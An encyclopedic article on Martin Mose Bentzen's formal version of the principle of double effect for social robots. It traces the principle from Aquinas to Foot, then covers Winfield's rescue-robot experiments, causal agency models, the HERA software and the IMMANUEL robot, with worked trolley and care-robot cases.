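# Martin Mose Bentzen's formal principle of double effect for social robots

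## Double effect and the robot rescue dilemma before 2016

The principle of double effect is a rule in moral philosophy about actions that have both a good and a bad result. It holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as an unintended side effect of a proportionate good, but may not aim at the harm or use it as the means to the good. Catholic theologians developed the rule over several centuries, and philosophers still argue about it in connection with war, medicine and self-defence. In 2016 Martin Mose Bentzen, a philosopher and logician at the Technical University of Denmark, applied it to social robots, which work among people. His paper *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* proposed a formal language in which one can determine whether the principle permits an action by checking whether a formula is true.

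Bentzen started from the premise that such robots will need ethical principles that go beyond consequentialism. Consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of an action make it right or wrong, suits engineers because a machine can put numbers on outcomes and add them up. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017), a paper on the software that grew out of this work, described the worry that a robot that merely optimises might choose an action that does considerable harm because the end result scores best. Suppose that several dying patients would recover if someone killed a healthy person and made a serum from the body. A machine that only counts lives will score the killing as the better option, because its calculation leaves out the fact that the healthy person's death is the means of saving the others. Most people think that this fact matters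 a great deal.

Such reasoning is also difficult to program into a robot because moral philosophers write in ordinary prose and rely on their readers' judgement, while a programmer needs a precise definition of every term. Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, argued that closing this gap was the field's main task and that formal logic could help. Double effect is a demanding test of that idea. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, whose 1949 account Bentzen cites, warned that the principle is "not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula" and that moralists who apply it to identical cases often reach opposite conclusions.

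### The four conditions

Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, gives the version that most later writers use. Someone who foresees that an action will have a good and a bad effect may perform it only if four things are true at once:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means that produces the good one.
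4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The first condition prevents the principle from justifying acts that the tradition counts as wrong in themselves, whatever their consequences. The second and third are easiest to see in two cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, such as an arms factory, and foresees that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. If both raids bring the same military gain and the same number of deaths, equally certain beforehand, adding up the outcomes does not distinguish them. Double effect prohibits the terror raid and permits the tactical one, provided that the target is important enough.

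Both pilots foresee the deaths, but only the terror bomber intends them. The raids also differ in their causal structure. In the terror raid, the deaths are a means because they cause the loss of morale. In the tactical raid, destroying the factory achieves the military aim, and the deaths are a side effect that contributes nothing to it. If all the civilians reached a shelter in time, the tactical bomber would lose nothing, but the terror bomber would have failed and would have a reason to come back.

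The two differences usually go together, since a person who adopts a means normally intends it. Mangan even treats the second condition as following from the third, because if one may not will a harm as a means, one certainly may not will it as the final goal. But an agent can also intend a harm that is not a means to the good effect. A pilot might bomb the factory for sound military reasons and also hope, out of hatred, to kill the people living next to it. The pilot would then intend their deaths, even though those deaths would do nothing to bring about the military gain. A version of the principle written for a machine therefore needs to record what the agent intends separately from what causes what.

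Popular accounts tend to forget the proportion condition. A harm can be unacceptable even if nobody intended it. The philosopher Philippa Foot recalled an actual case of merchants who sold oil for cooking although they knew it was poisonous. They were murderers even though the deaths were not part of their plan. Older writers took proportion to involve more than subtracting the harm from the good. According to a seventeenth-century treatise that Mangan quotes, the reason for acting must be stronger when the evil is greater, when the act is closer to it, when it is more certain to follow, and when there are fewer ways to prevent it afterwards. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that a person who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so, which means that the agent has to consider the alternatives as well as the action itself.

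### From Aquinas to the runaway tram

Historians usually begin with Thomas Aquinas, who asked in the thirteenth century *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* He answered that one act can have two effects, here saving one's own life and killing the attacker, and that the act is lawful if the defender intends only the first and uses no more force than necessary. Whether this is already the modern principle depends on what Aquinas meant by "intend". If he meant only a person's final goal, the defender may choose the attacker's death as a means, which the third condition forbids. Vicente Alonso defended that reading in 1937, but Mangan thought it more reasonable to suppose that Aquinas's "intend" covers means too. The sixteenth-century commentator Cajetan certainly read the passage this way, and in 1647 a treatise by the Carmelite theologians of Salamanca stated the conditions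 in a form that applied to all of moral theology.

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, brought the doctrine to a wider philosophical audience and gave it its most famous example. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both can save five people by causing one death, yet most people would tell the driver to steer towards the one man and would be appalled at the judge. Double effect offers an explanation, because the judge needs the man's death to save the hostages, whereas the driver only needs to steer away from the five. If the man on the track survived by finding a foothold at the side of the tunnel, the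 driver would have no reason to kill him, but the judge would have to find another way to kill the innocent man if hanging him proved difficult.

Foot nevertheless came to reject the doctrine. In one of her counterexamples, a hospital can save five patients by making a certain gas, but doing so releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. That patient's death would plainly be a side effect and not a means of saving the five, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot concluded that the important distinction is between injuring people and failing to help them, and that the duty not to injure is normally stricter. Her objection seems to me a serious one for robot builders.

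 A machine that applied the four conditions, and measured proportion by counting lives, would go ahead and make the gas.

### Winfield's rescue robot

Bentzen took his test dilemma from laboratory experiments with a small wheeled robot, which Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) reported in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. They named the robot A, after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Robot A ran a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which the researchers call a consequence engine. Every half second, the engine simulated the robot's possible next moves and predicted the consequences of each for A and for anyone else nearby. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could cover some 300 simulated seconds in each half second, enough to test about thirty moves with a look-ahead of ten seconds each.

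The software then gave each predicted outcome a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole in the ground:

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
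| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

The robot chooses its move by a short rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the move least dangerous to the human, which here is the collision. The rule resembles Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Winfield and colleagues cautioned that an ethicist might not accept such a robot as ethical in any formal sense.

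The collision is an odd case for double effect. It is a mild harm, and it is the means of keeping the human out of the hole. Hardly anyone would object, because the person who is bumped is also the person who benefits, much as a surgeon may amputate a limb to save a patient. But the scores don't reflect whether the same person is harmed and helped, so the method would also approve bumping one person for the sake of another whenever that gave a lower score. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Winfield described the robot's ethics as consequentialist. He justified this on practical grounds, since a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to think how to build a robot that follows duties or virtues.

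The researchers marked out a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. Other robots, which could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, stood in for the humans. When one of them, H, drove straight towards the hole, robot A left its own route and moved into H's path. H's obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and A went on to its goal. This succeeded in every run.

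The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Winfield (2014) gives the counts for 33 runs in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*. A saved one of the two robots in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 runs, about 42%, it saved neither, although there was clearly time to reach one of them.

The videos showed that A would start towards one robot, turn almost at once towards the other, and lose so much time that both reached the hole. Winfield called this dithering. The consequence engine started afresh every half second with no memory of its previous choice, and because the two robots were in equal danger, its scores did not consistently favour rescuing either one. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) gives the same explanation. The successes were largely luck. The robots never started from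 exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and A reached that robot before the scores were tied again.

Almost any tie-breaking rule would have done better, even a coin toss, as long as the robot stuck to the result. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left such a rule out because they thought the choice should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. The dithering is a control fault, and a principle that only sorts actions into permitted and forbidden would not fix it. Bentzen used double effect to address the separate moral question of whether a robot may save one person when it foresees that another will fall.

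### A causal graph for a trolley switch

A machine can distinguish a means from a side effect only if it has a record of what causes what. For this record, Bentzen borrowed the causal graph from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. Each effect has a structural equation, a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables.

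Take a runaway trolley that is heading for five people. A bystander can throw a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Every variable is either 1 (it happens) or 0 (it does not):

```
turn     := throw
one_dies := turn
five_die := not turn
```

The variable *throw* has no equation, because the bystander decides it. If *throw* is 1, then *turn* is 1, *one_dies* is 1 and *five_die* is 0. If *throw* is 0, the trolley stays on its track and the five die. Lindner and colleagues use an even smaller model, which omits *turn* and links the action directly to the deaths. Bentzen's framework also puts actions at the root of the graph, so one can calculate all the consequences once every agent has acted.

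Unlike an ordinary equals sign, the sign := works in one direction only. Suppose rust has jammed the rails so that the trolley cannot turn. To model this, one deletes the first equation, sets *turn* to 0 and leaves the rest alone. The five now die even if the bystander throws the switch. With an ordinary equation, the trolley's failure to turn would wrongly imply that nobody had thrown the switch. This method of overriding one variable and recalculating those that depend on it later allowed Bentzen and Lindner to define a cause formally.

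Even without that definition, the graph shows how one event leads to another, which a list of outcomes does not. Two arrows leave *turn*, one to the death of the one person and the other to the fate of the five, and no arrow connects those two results. If the bystander instead pushes someone in front of the trolley to stop it, one arrow runs from the push to the trolley's impact on that person, and another runs from the impact to the rescue of the five.

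## Bentzen's 2016 proposal

Bentzen presented the double effect paper at Robophilosophy 2016, a conference in Aarhus, Denmark, on social robots. The programme book, Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy 2016 / TRANSOR 2016* (2016), lists it as a half-hour talk on 19 October. He also contributed the abstract on the central challenge in robot ethics, which outlines a wider framework in which double effect is one of several principles. Bentzen's background was in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In his lecture slides *Formal Ethics for Social Robots* (2017), he mentions a 2010 doctoral thesis on systems of obligations for several agents.

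### Choices, causes and intentions

A causal graph shows what follows from an action but doesn't define what it is for an agent to choose, so Bentzen turned to STIT theory (short for "seeing to it that"). The philosopher John Horty set out this theory in his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*. In a STIT model of a single moment, each agent has a few options, and all the agents choose at the same time. An agent sees to it that something happens if the agent's choice guarantees it, whatever the others do.

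Such a model represents which results a choice guarantees, but not how they come about. In the case of the person pushed in front of the trolley, it would not show that the death brought about the rescue. Bentzen therefore joined the two theories by placing the agents' choices at the root of Pearl's graph.

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, cite the 2016 paper for the order in which to work out the consequences. Those that depend only on actions and background facts come first, then those that depend on the first group, and so on down the graph. This gives exactly one answer as long as no variable depends on itself, directly or through others. The model doesn't predict what anyone will choose. Bentzen left open whether the choice is undetermined or just unknown to the modeller. For a robot, something outside the model,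 such as its control program, will determine the choice.

The framework also includes values and intentions. Bentzen represented an agent's intentions as the set of consequences the agent aims at. Anything the action causes outside this set is unintended, but whether it is also a mere side effect depends on the graph.

Bentzen intended his model for more than double effect. It can represent the difference between an agent whose choice influenced a harm and a bystander whose choice made no difference. It can also represent overdetermination, where two agents each do enough to cause the same harm. A designer could use the model to compare combinations of actions before a robot acts, or to work out whose actions contributed to an accident.

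### Permission as a formula

A formula in logic is a statement that is either true or false in a given model. In the trolley model with the switch, the formula "*one_dies* and not *five_die*" is true if the bystander throws the switch and false otherwise. An extra symbol for intention allows formulas such as "the bystander intends *one_dies*", which is false if the bystander's set of intentions contains only the survival of the five.

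*The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* uses a Boolean formula to decide whether an action is permitted. The traditional conditions must all hold at once, so the formula can be thought of as a series of clauses joined by "and". If any clause is false, the principle forbids the action. The formula has a finite number of variables, each either true or false, so a computer can evaluate it without making moral judgements. Whoever builds the model has to make those judgements, deciding which consequences to include, how bad each one is and what the robot intends.

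In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart-home controller that follows the principle of double effect, using a formalisation they credit to the 2016 paper. Their version has actions, background facts, consequences, equations, utilities and intentions, and tests an action against five conditions. But they take their definition of a cause from the later HERA software, so their account is weak evidence for how Bentzen defined a means in 2016.

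Bentzen presented his framework as going beyond Horty's theory of obligation, a purely consequentialist theory whose formulas contain only the values of outcomes. Formulas in Bentzen's framework can also refer to what the agent intends and how the results come about.

### The two-person rescue

In the plain form of Winfield's dilemma, robot A can save either H or H2, but not both. Bentzen's abstract announces a solution to the dilemma without spelling it out. What follows is a reconstruction, which applies Mangan's four traditional conditions in words. Two equations are enough to describe the situation:

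```
H_falls  := not save_H
H2_falls := not save_H2
```

Robot A can perform *save_H* or *save_H2*, or it can stand still. If it goes to H, the act of driving across the floor is harmless in itself, and A intends H's safety, not H2's fall. If H2 happened to stop at the edge, H would be just as safe, because A would still be blocking H's way. H2's fall is therefore not a means of saving H, and the graph has no arrow from one to the other.

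Saving H is proportionate because, compared with standing still, it saves one person and leaves nobody worse off. H2's fall is not an effect of the rescue, since H2 would have fallen if A had stood still, and the equation for *H2_falls* does not contain *save_H*. If the fall were counted against the rescue, one person saved and one lost would cancel out, and a rule that demanded more good than harm would forbid saving H. It would forbid saving H2 for the same reason, so A would absurdly have to stand by while both fell in. Saving a life is also a grave enough reason to accept a fall that A could have prevented only by abandoning H.

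So the principle permits rescuing H and, by the same reasoning, rescuing H2. It does not rank the two rescues or require the robot to rescue anyone, because it only establishes what is permissible.

The dilemma needs a small change to show what double effect adds to Winfield's danger scores. Suppose A is too far away to block H, but could push H2 into the hole, where H would detect H2 as an obstacle and steer away. The final scores are the same as in the ordinary rescue, 0 for H and 10 for H2, so a rule that considers only those scores gives no reason to forbid the push. Double effect forbids it because H is safe only as a result of H2's fall.

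### Different principles for different settings

In the companion abstract, Bentzen argued for a "principled ethical contextualism", in which different principles apply in different settings. For most civilian robots, including self-driving cars and many rescue robots, he favoured a causal version of the Pareto principle. The robot should act so that the effects of its action make things better for most of the people involved and worse for none. In disasters where many lives may be at stake, and in military settings, a robot might have to follow a less strict principle such as double effect. He allowed for simple utilitarianism, which seeks the best total outcome, only in very remote cases.

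The differences are large. Applied to the two trolley cases, in which one person's death saves five, the principles give these verdicts:

| Principle | Where it would apply | Throw the switch | Push a man in front of the trolley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto (2016 version) | Most civilian settings | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Disasters and military settings | Permissible | Forbidden |
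| Utilitarianism | Very remote cases | Permissible | Permissible |

This order makes some sense. People would hardly want to share the streets with cars that are allowed to sacrifice one of them whenever that would save more people. But after an earthquake, a robot that is never allowed to make anyone worse off might be unable to do much good.

Bentzen acknowledged that it is hard to find precise criteria for deciding which setting a robot is in. A pile-up on a foggy motorway involves civilian cars, but it is also an emergency in which many people could die. Whether a car may swerve away from five people and into one would depend on how someone had classified the scene. Even Winfield's test case is hard to place, since Bentzen assigned many rescue robots to the Pareto principle but used double effect for this one. The choice of principle may matter little in an ordinary rescue, which leaves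 nobody worse off than if the robot had stood still, but it would matter a great deal if the robot had to endanger one person to reach several others.

In 2021 Bentzen returned to the subject of context with Dennis and two other co-authors. Their paper, *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, describes a context by a logical formula, such as "it is night". When the formula becomes true, the program changes some of the values in its model. In one example, a smart home counts poor visibility as −10 during the day and evening but as 0 at night, when people don't need to see. If two contexts can hold at the same time, they must agree on every value that both set. This method handles changes in what matters to people, but the ethical principle stays the same, so it does not help a robot decide when to switch from the Pareto principle to double effect.

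### Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's criticism

On the morning of Bentzen's talk in Aarhus, the logician Selmer Bringsjord gave a plenary lecture on whether computational logicians could engineer robots with practical wisdom. A year later, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, both at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, published their own formalisation of double effect in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). They called Bentzen's work "an important first step", but said that it covered only a simple version of the doctrine and that nobody had turned it into a working program. Two other groups, Berreby and colleagues and Pereira and Saptawijaya, had already implemented the doctrine with logic programming.

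Much of their version restates the traditional conditions, but they also require the net good to exceed a positive threshold, γ. In their trolley simulations, each death counted as −1 and γ was 0.5. Switching the trolley saved two people and killed one, and it passed. Pushing someone in front of the trolley had the same balance of lives and failed only because the death was a means.

A threshold is closer to the traditional demand for a proportionately grave reason, since a trivial surplus of good no longer justifies serious harm, but someone still has to choose the number. In the two-person rescue, it also matters more which effects the modeller counts, because trading one life for one falls below any positive threshold. If the modeller counted H2's fall as an effect of saving H, the robot could not permissibly save either person.

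To identify a means, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect and check whether the good effect still follows. Switching the trolley still saves the two without the person on the side track, but nothing stops the trolley without the person who was pushed. They concede that the definition is "far from perfect", because it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object.

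Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's most unusual condition is that, if the action has bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and that it did not have to act. Suppose two robots carry out the same rescue, but one of them would gladly have arranged the emergency in order to perform it. This condition would distinguish them even if the others did not. It is very hard to compute because the program has to reason about what the agent would prefer if things were otherwise. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it for future work, so their simulations did not test it.

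Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also objected more generally to using ordinary logic for mental states. Ordinary logic is extensional, which means that replacing a name with another name for the same thing doesn't change whether a statement is true. This rule fails for statements about knowledge. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, and Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. Substituting "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" implies that the detective does know this, which is a contradiction. The same problem arises with intentions. A pilot may intend to bomb the building on the corner without realising that it is a hospital. Substituting "the hospital" for "the building on the corner" would give the pilot an intention to bomb a hospital, and double effect would then condemn the pilot for the wrong reason. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord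 therefore use a logic with separate operators for knowledge, belief, desire and intention, which prevent such substitutions.

They directed this objection at the two logic-programming systems, and it applies to Bentzen's only by extension. A set of intended consequences probably avoids the contradiction itself. If the model contains only true-or-false variables, it has no names to substitute for one another, so *bomb_building* can be in the set while *bomb_hospital* is not. But such a model cannot express what a robot believes or why it has a particular intention. In the trolley simulations, by contrast, the program derives its intention to save the two people from its knowledge of the situation and its belief that it ought to save them, although the programmers supplied the obligation by hand.

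Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a robot's utilities are not enough to determine its intentions. They describe two self-driving systems that have the same utilities and the same options, and that must hit either a dog or a human. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Both hit the dog, but only the system without that intention complies with double effect. Checking a robot against the principle therefore requires separate information about what it intends.

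The HERA software, which Bentzen and Lindner had begun in 2016, soon answered the complaint about computation. It did not supply a logic of mental states, and in the version that Lindner and colleagues published in 2017, the modeller still enters a list of intentions for each action. When Dennis and colleagues built on HERA's Kantian model, which needs a similar list of goals, they found that users had trouble specifying the goals of each action. Their program instead infers these goals by counting a consequence as a goal if the action causes it and it appears on a general list of the system's goals, which someone still has to write.

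## The 2017 definition in causal models

In 2017 Felix Lindner and Bernhard Nebel, computer scientists at the University of Freiburg, published with Bentzen the definition of double effect that HERA uses. It combines Bentzen's idea of treating an ethical principle as a formula with a test of causation inspired by the work of the computer scientist Joseph Halpern.

### The parts of a model

They represent a moral choice as a causal agency model, which has six parts:

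- *A* is the set of actions open to the agent.
- *C* is the set of possible consequences.
- *F* contains a structural equation for each consequence.
- *I* lists what the agent intends by each action.
- *u* gives actions and consequences a utility, a whole number that is positive for good things and negative for bad ones.
- *W* is the set of options. In each option the agent performs exactly one action.

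The trolley case, with the variables renamed for readability, looks like this:

```
Actions:     throw, refrain
Equations:   one_dies := throw
             five_die := not throw
Utilities:   one_dies = -1     not one_dies = +1
             five_die = -5     not five_die = +5
Intentions:  throw: {throw, not five_die}
```

Since every variable is either true or false, the model cannot represent the traditional requirement that the reason be stronger when the harm is more certain.

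The list of intentions must include the action itself and may not contain both a variable and its negation. The action must also causally influence every consequence on the list. Otherwise, the modeller can list whatever seems right. In slides from the same year, Bentzen added a seventh part, *B*, for background facts that the agent doesn't control.

### The but-for test

One thing is a but-for cause of another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. To check this, one switches the suspected cause off, recalculates whatever depends on it and looks at whether the effect has disappeared. In symbols, *y* is a but-for cause of *φ* (written *y* ⇝ *φ*) in option *w* of model *M* if:

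```
M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ      and      M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ
```

The sign ⊨ means that the formula on the right is true in the situation on the left, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". *M*{¬*y*} is the model with *y* forced to be false.

Lindner and Bentzen illustrate the test with a reading lamp. The light goes on if someone presses the switch and the bulb is not broken, and the person can read a book if the light is on. Suppose the bulb works and the person presses the switch. If one sets *press* to false and recalculates, the light is off and the person can't read, so pressing the switch is a but-for cause of being able to read. The light being on is also a but-for cause, because forcing it off makes reading impossible even when the switch is pressed.

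The 2017 paper words the recalculation badly. Taken literally, its definition keeps every variable other than *y* at its old value, so nothing would ever cause anything else. Bentzen's slides give the rule that the examples follow, the same one used for the trolley's jammed rails. Other actions keep their values, so switching off *throw* does not switch on *refrain*, and the test compares the action with a world in which the agent does neither.

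But-for causation is the simplest kind that Halpern discusses, and it misses causes when two things would each have been enough to produce the effect. If someone shoots a man who is about to die of poison, the shot is not a but-for cause of his death, because he would have died without it. Lindner and Bentzen accept this limitation, which affects the sinking boat case in the 2017 paper but none of the cases below.

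Lindner and colleagues call everything that an action causes in this sense a "direct consequence". The name is a little misleading, because any number of steps can come between the action and the consequence. For example, being able to read is a direct consequence of pressing the switch, even though it depends on the light.

Their definition of a direct consequence mentions only variables, but the examples also count negated variables, such as "the five do not die". Without them, the only consequence counted for throwing the switch in the trolley model would be a death, so the action would have a total utility of −1 and the principle would forbid it.

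### The five conditions

An action *a* is permissible if it meets all five of these conditions:

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The action itself is good or neutral | *u*(*a*) ≥ 0 |
| 2 | The agent intends nothing bad | For every *c*: if *Ic*, then *u*(*c*) ≥ 0 |
| 3 | The agent intends something good | For some *c*: *Ic* and *u*(*c*) > 0 |
| 4 | No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one | For no *c* and *d*: *c* ⇝ *d*, *u*(*c*) < 0 and *u*(*d*) > 0 |
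| 5 | The utilities of everything the action causes add up to more than zero | *u*(*cons*ₐ) > 0 |

Here *Ic* means that the agent intends *c*, and *cons*ₐ stands for all the direct consequences of *a* taken together.

Conditions 2 and 3 split Mangan's second condition in two. *Machine Ethics*, a set of University of Edinburgh teaching slides about HERA, treats them as one and so lists four conditions.

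Condition 2 relies on a list of intentions that the modeller writes and the program takes as given. For condition 4, the program finds the means itself by running the but-for test on each pair of a bad consequence and a good one. A designer therefore can't make an action satisfy condition 4 by leaving a harm off the list of intentions. Condition 2 is still needed for harms that aren't a means to any good consequence, such as the deaths that the hateful pilot hopes for, but it rules out an action on account of such harms only if the modeller has listed them.

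Condition 4 also applies when the agent has no interest in the good that the harm produces. Suppose the person on the side track is an organ donor whose death saves a patient in a hospital. If the modeller adds the patient to the trolley model, a bad consequence causes a good one, so the principle forbids throwing the switch. The traditional rule would not forbid it, because the agent is trying to save the five and may never have heard of the patient.

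Condition 5 formalizes the demand for a proportionately grave reason as a sum. It has no threshold like Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's γ, so if each life counts for one point, a robot could let 100 people die as a side effect of saving 101. It also does not compare the action with its alternatives, which the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* requires.

In the 2017 definition, Lindner and colleagues sum only the consequences that the action causes, while Dennis and Fisher sum every consequence that holds after the action, whatever caused it. The difference changes the verdict on Winfield's two-person rescue. Suppose H's safety is worth +1 and H2's fall −1, and the robot goes to H. The rescue does not cause the fall, so the 2017 definition leaves the fall out and permits the rescue with a total of +1. Dennis and Fisher's formula gives 0, and the total must be positive, so the robot may not save H.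 The 2017 version seems clearly better here.

### The trolley, the lie and the hacked vehicle

Throwing the trolley switch meets all five conditions. The act has no utility of its own in the model, so it is neutral and meets condition 1. The bystander intends only that the five survive, which is worth +5, so conditions 2 and 3 hold. To test condition 4, one sets *one_dies* to false while keeping *throw* true. The equation for *five_die* contains only *throw*, so the five still survive, and the one death is therefore not a means of saving them. The total utility is −1 + 5 = 4, so condition 5 holds.

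The verdict changes if the bystander has to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien* (Möllney 2019), a Freiburg bachelor's thesis on how a program can give reasons for its verdicts, includes HERA's input file for this case. One death again counts as −1 and five survivors as +5, so the total is still 4. The verdict differs because of a single structural equation, which makes the survival of the five depend on the man's death. If one switches off his death, the five die, so the action fails condition 4.

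The second of the 2017 paper's cases that matters here concerns a care robot in the home of an elderly man, Mr. Smith. The robot is supposed to get him to exercise and eat healthily, but he is very unmotivated. It considers telling him, falsely, that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. The lie would work in four steps:

```
false_belief := lie
motivated    := false_belief
exercises    := motivated
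healthy      := exercises
```

The false belief has a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. The robot intends only that Mr. Smith be healthy.

If one treats the lie itself as neutral, it meets condition 1. It also meets conditions 2 and 3, because health is good and the false belief is not listed as an intention. The total is −1 + 5 = 4, the same as for the trolley switch, so the lie meets condition 5 too. But if one removes the false belief, Mr. Smith is no longer motivated, doesn't exercise and doesn't become healthy. The false belief is therefore a but-for cause of his health, so condition 4 forbids the lie. Raising the value of his health from 5 to 500 would make no difference, because condition 4 depends only on whether a consequence is good or bad, not on how good or bad it is.

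Lindner and colleagues also describe a model for people who think lying is wrong in itself. It assigns the −1 to the action instead of to the false belief, so the lie fails condition 1. Möllney's input file takes this approach and leaves out the false belief. The verdict is the same, but a robot explaining it would give a different reason.

Bentzen's slides contain a third case, in which a hacked self-driving vehicle threatens four people. The agent can stop it by pushing a small car into its path, which smashes the car and kills one person. The equations amount to this:

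```
car_smashed  := push
av_stopped   := push and car_smashed
four_survive := push and car_smashed and av_stopped
```

Bentzen lists the intentions as pushing the car, stopping the vehicle and saving the four, and leaves out the smashed car. He gives no utilities or verdict, so this reconstruction assigns −1 to the smashed car, for the person who dies, +4 to the survival of the four, and 0 to everything else. The action then meets conditions 1, 2 and 3, and the total utility is 3, which satisfies condition 5.

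Condition 4 still forbids the push, because if *car_smashed* is forced to be false while *push* stays true, the vehicle doesn't stop and the four don't survive. The agent might sincerely say it wanted only to stop the vehicle, not to crash it, but the program can determine that the crash was a means without relying on the agent's description of its plan.

The result still depends on the equations. Suppose a careless modeller wrote *av_stopped := push*, on the grounds that pushing the car stops the vehicle, and *four_survive := av_stopped*. Switching off the crash would then change nothing else, so the same action would be permissible. Computing the means protects against a list of intentions chosen to suit the desired verdict, but a modeller can still make a harmful action permissible through the choice of equations.

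### Utilitarian and Pareto verdicts

HERA can apply several principles to the same model, which makes them easy to compare. Its utilitarian principle adds up the utilities of everything that is true in each option and permits only the options with the highest total. Throwing the trolley switch scores 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the bystander must throw it. Lying to Mr. Smith also scores 4, while refraining scores −5 because it leaves him unhealthy, so the robot must lie.

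The 2017 Pareto principle permits an option unless another one dominates it. One option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones and is better in at least one respect. The one person dies if the switch is thrown, and the five die if it isn't, so neither option dominates the other and both are permissible. Lying to Mr. Smith and refraining are also both permissible, because lying improves his health but gives him a false belief.

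| Principle | Throw the switch | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Pareto (2017) | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear |

The double effect entries for refraining are unclear because refraining causes nothing in these models.

This Pareto principle is much more permissive than Bentzen's 2016 version, which forbade throwing the switch. It permits almost anything that involves a trade-off, because an option that is better in even one respect is not dominated. It would be a poor safeguard on its own, since it would also let a robot sacrifice five people to save one.

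Lindner and colleagues included both the utilitarian and Pareto principles because, in a study they cite, the two disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult. Neither principle depends on intentions or causes, and in the table the lie and the switch get different results only under double effect.

### HERA and IMMANUEL

The core of HERA is a model checker, a program that determines whether a formula is true in a given model. A programmer writes a causal agency model in a text file, listing its actions, consequences, equations, utilities and intentions, then loads the file in Python and selects an action and a principle. The program calculates the action's consequences, evaluates the principle, and returns a verdict with the conditions that the action meets or violates. Programmers can also check their own formulas.

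In 2017 the library included utilitarianism, double effect, the Pareto principle and a "Do-No-Harm" principle, which forbids any action with negative consequences. Lindner and colleagues gave three reasons for offering a choice of principles. An action that satisfies several principles may be acceptable to more people, a robot can hesitate and ask for advice when its principles conflict, and designers can give different robots different moral personalities. This leaves open what a robot should do if its principles conflict and nobody is there to ask.

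The library later gained a version in the logic-programming language Prolog, and the Edinburgh slides use it for a practical class that includes Winfield's rescue robot. The newest release of the Python package listed on piwheels' *ethics* download page dates from October 2019. Dennis and colleagues have rebuilt HERA as a system called Juno, in a framework for checking that software agents behave as specified.

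Lindner and colleagues put HERA into a talking robot named IMMANUEL, short for "Interactive Moral Machine bAsed oN mUltiple Ethical principLes". In *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner describe it as a 3D-printed head that can move its eyes and jaw. A text-to-speech program produces its voice and times its mouth movements. When someone asks about the lie to Mr. Smith, IMMANUEL can answer that double effect forbids it because "doing so would mean to utilize a bad means".

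The designers stored the sentence patterns and head movements in a database to give the impression that the robot is thinking. The model checker produces the verdict and identifies the violated condition, so the explanation reflects the actual calculation. But IMMANUEL did not work out for itself what was at stake. Möllney reported in 2019 that it could reach a decision once it had a causal model and a principle. Lindner and colleagues said that having to build these models by hand was a main limitation of their work.

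### Talking to the robot about lying

In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017) tested how people responded to the robot IMMANUEL. Each participant talked with it about whether lying was permissible in a particular situation. The robot first said it was unsure, then disagreed with the participant's view and finally asked for a justification.

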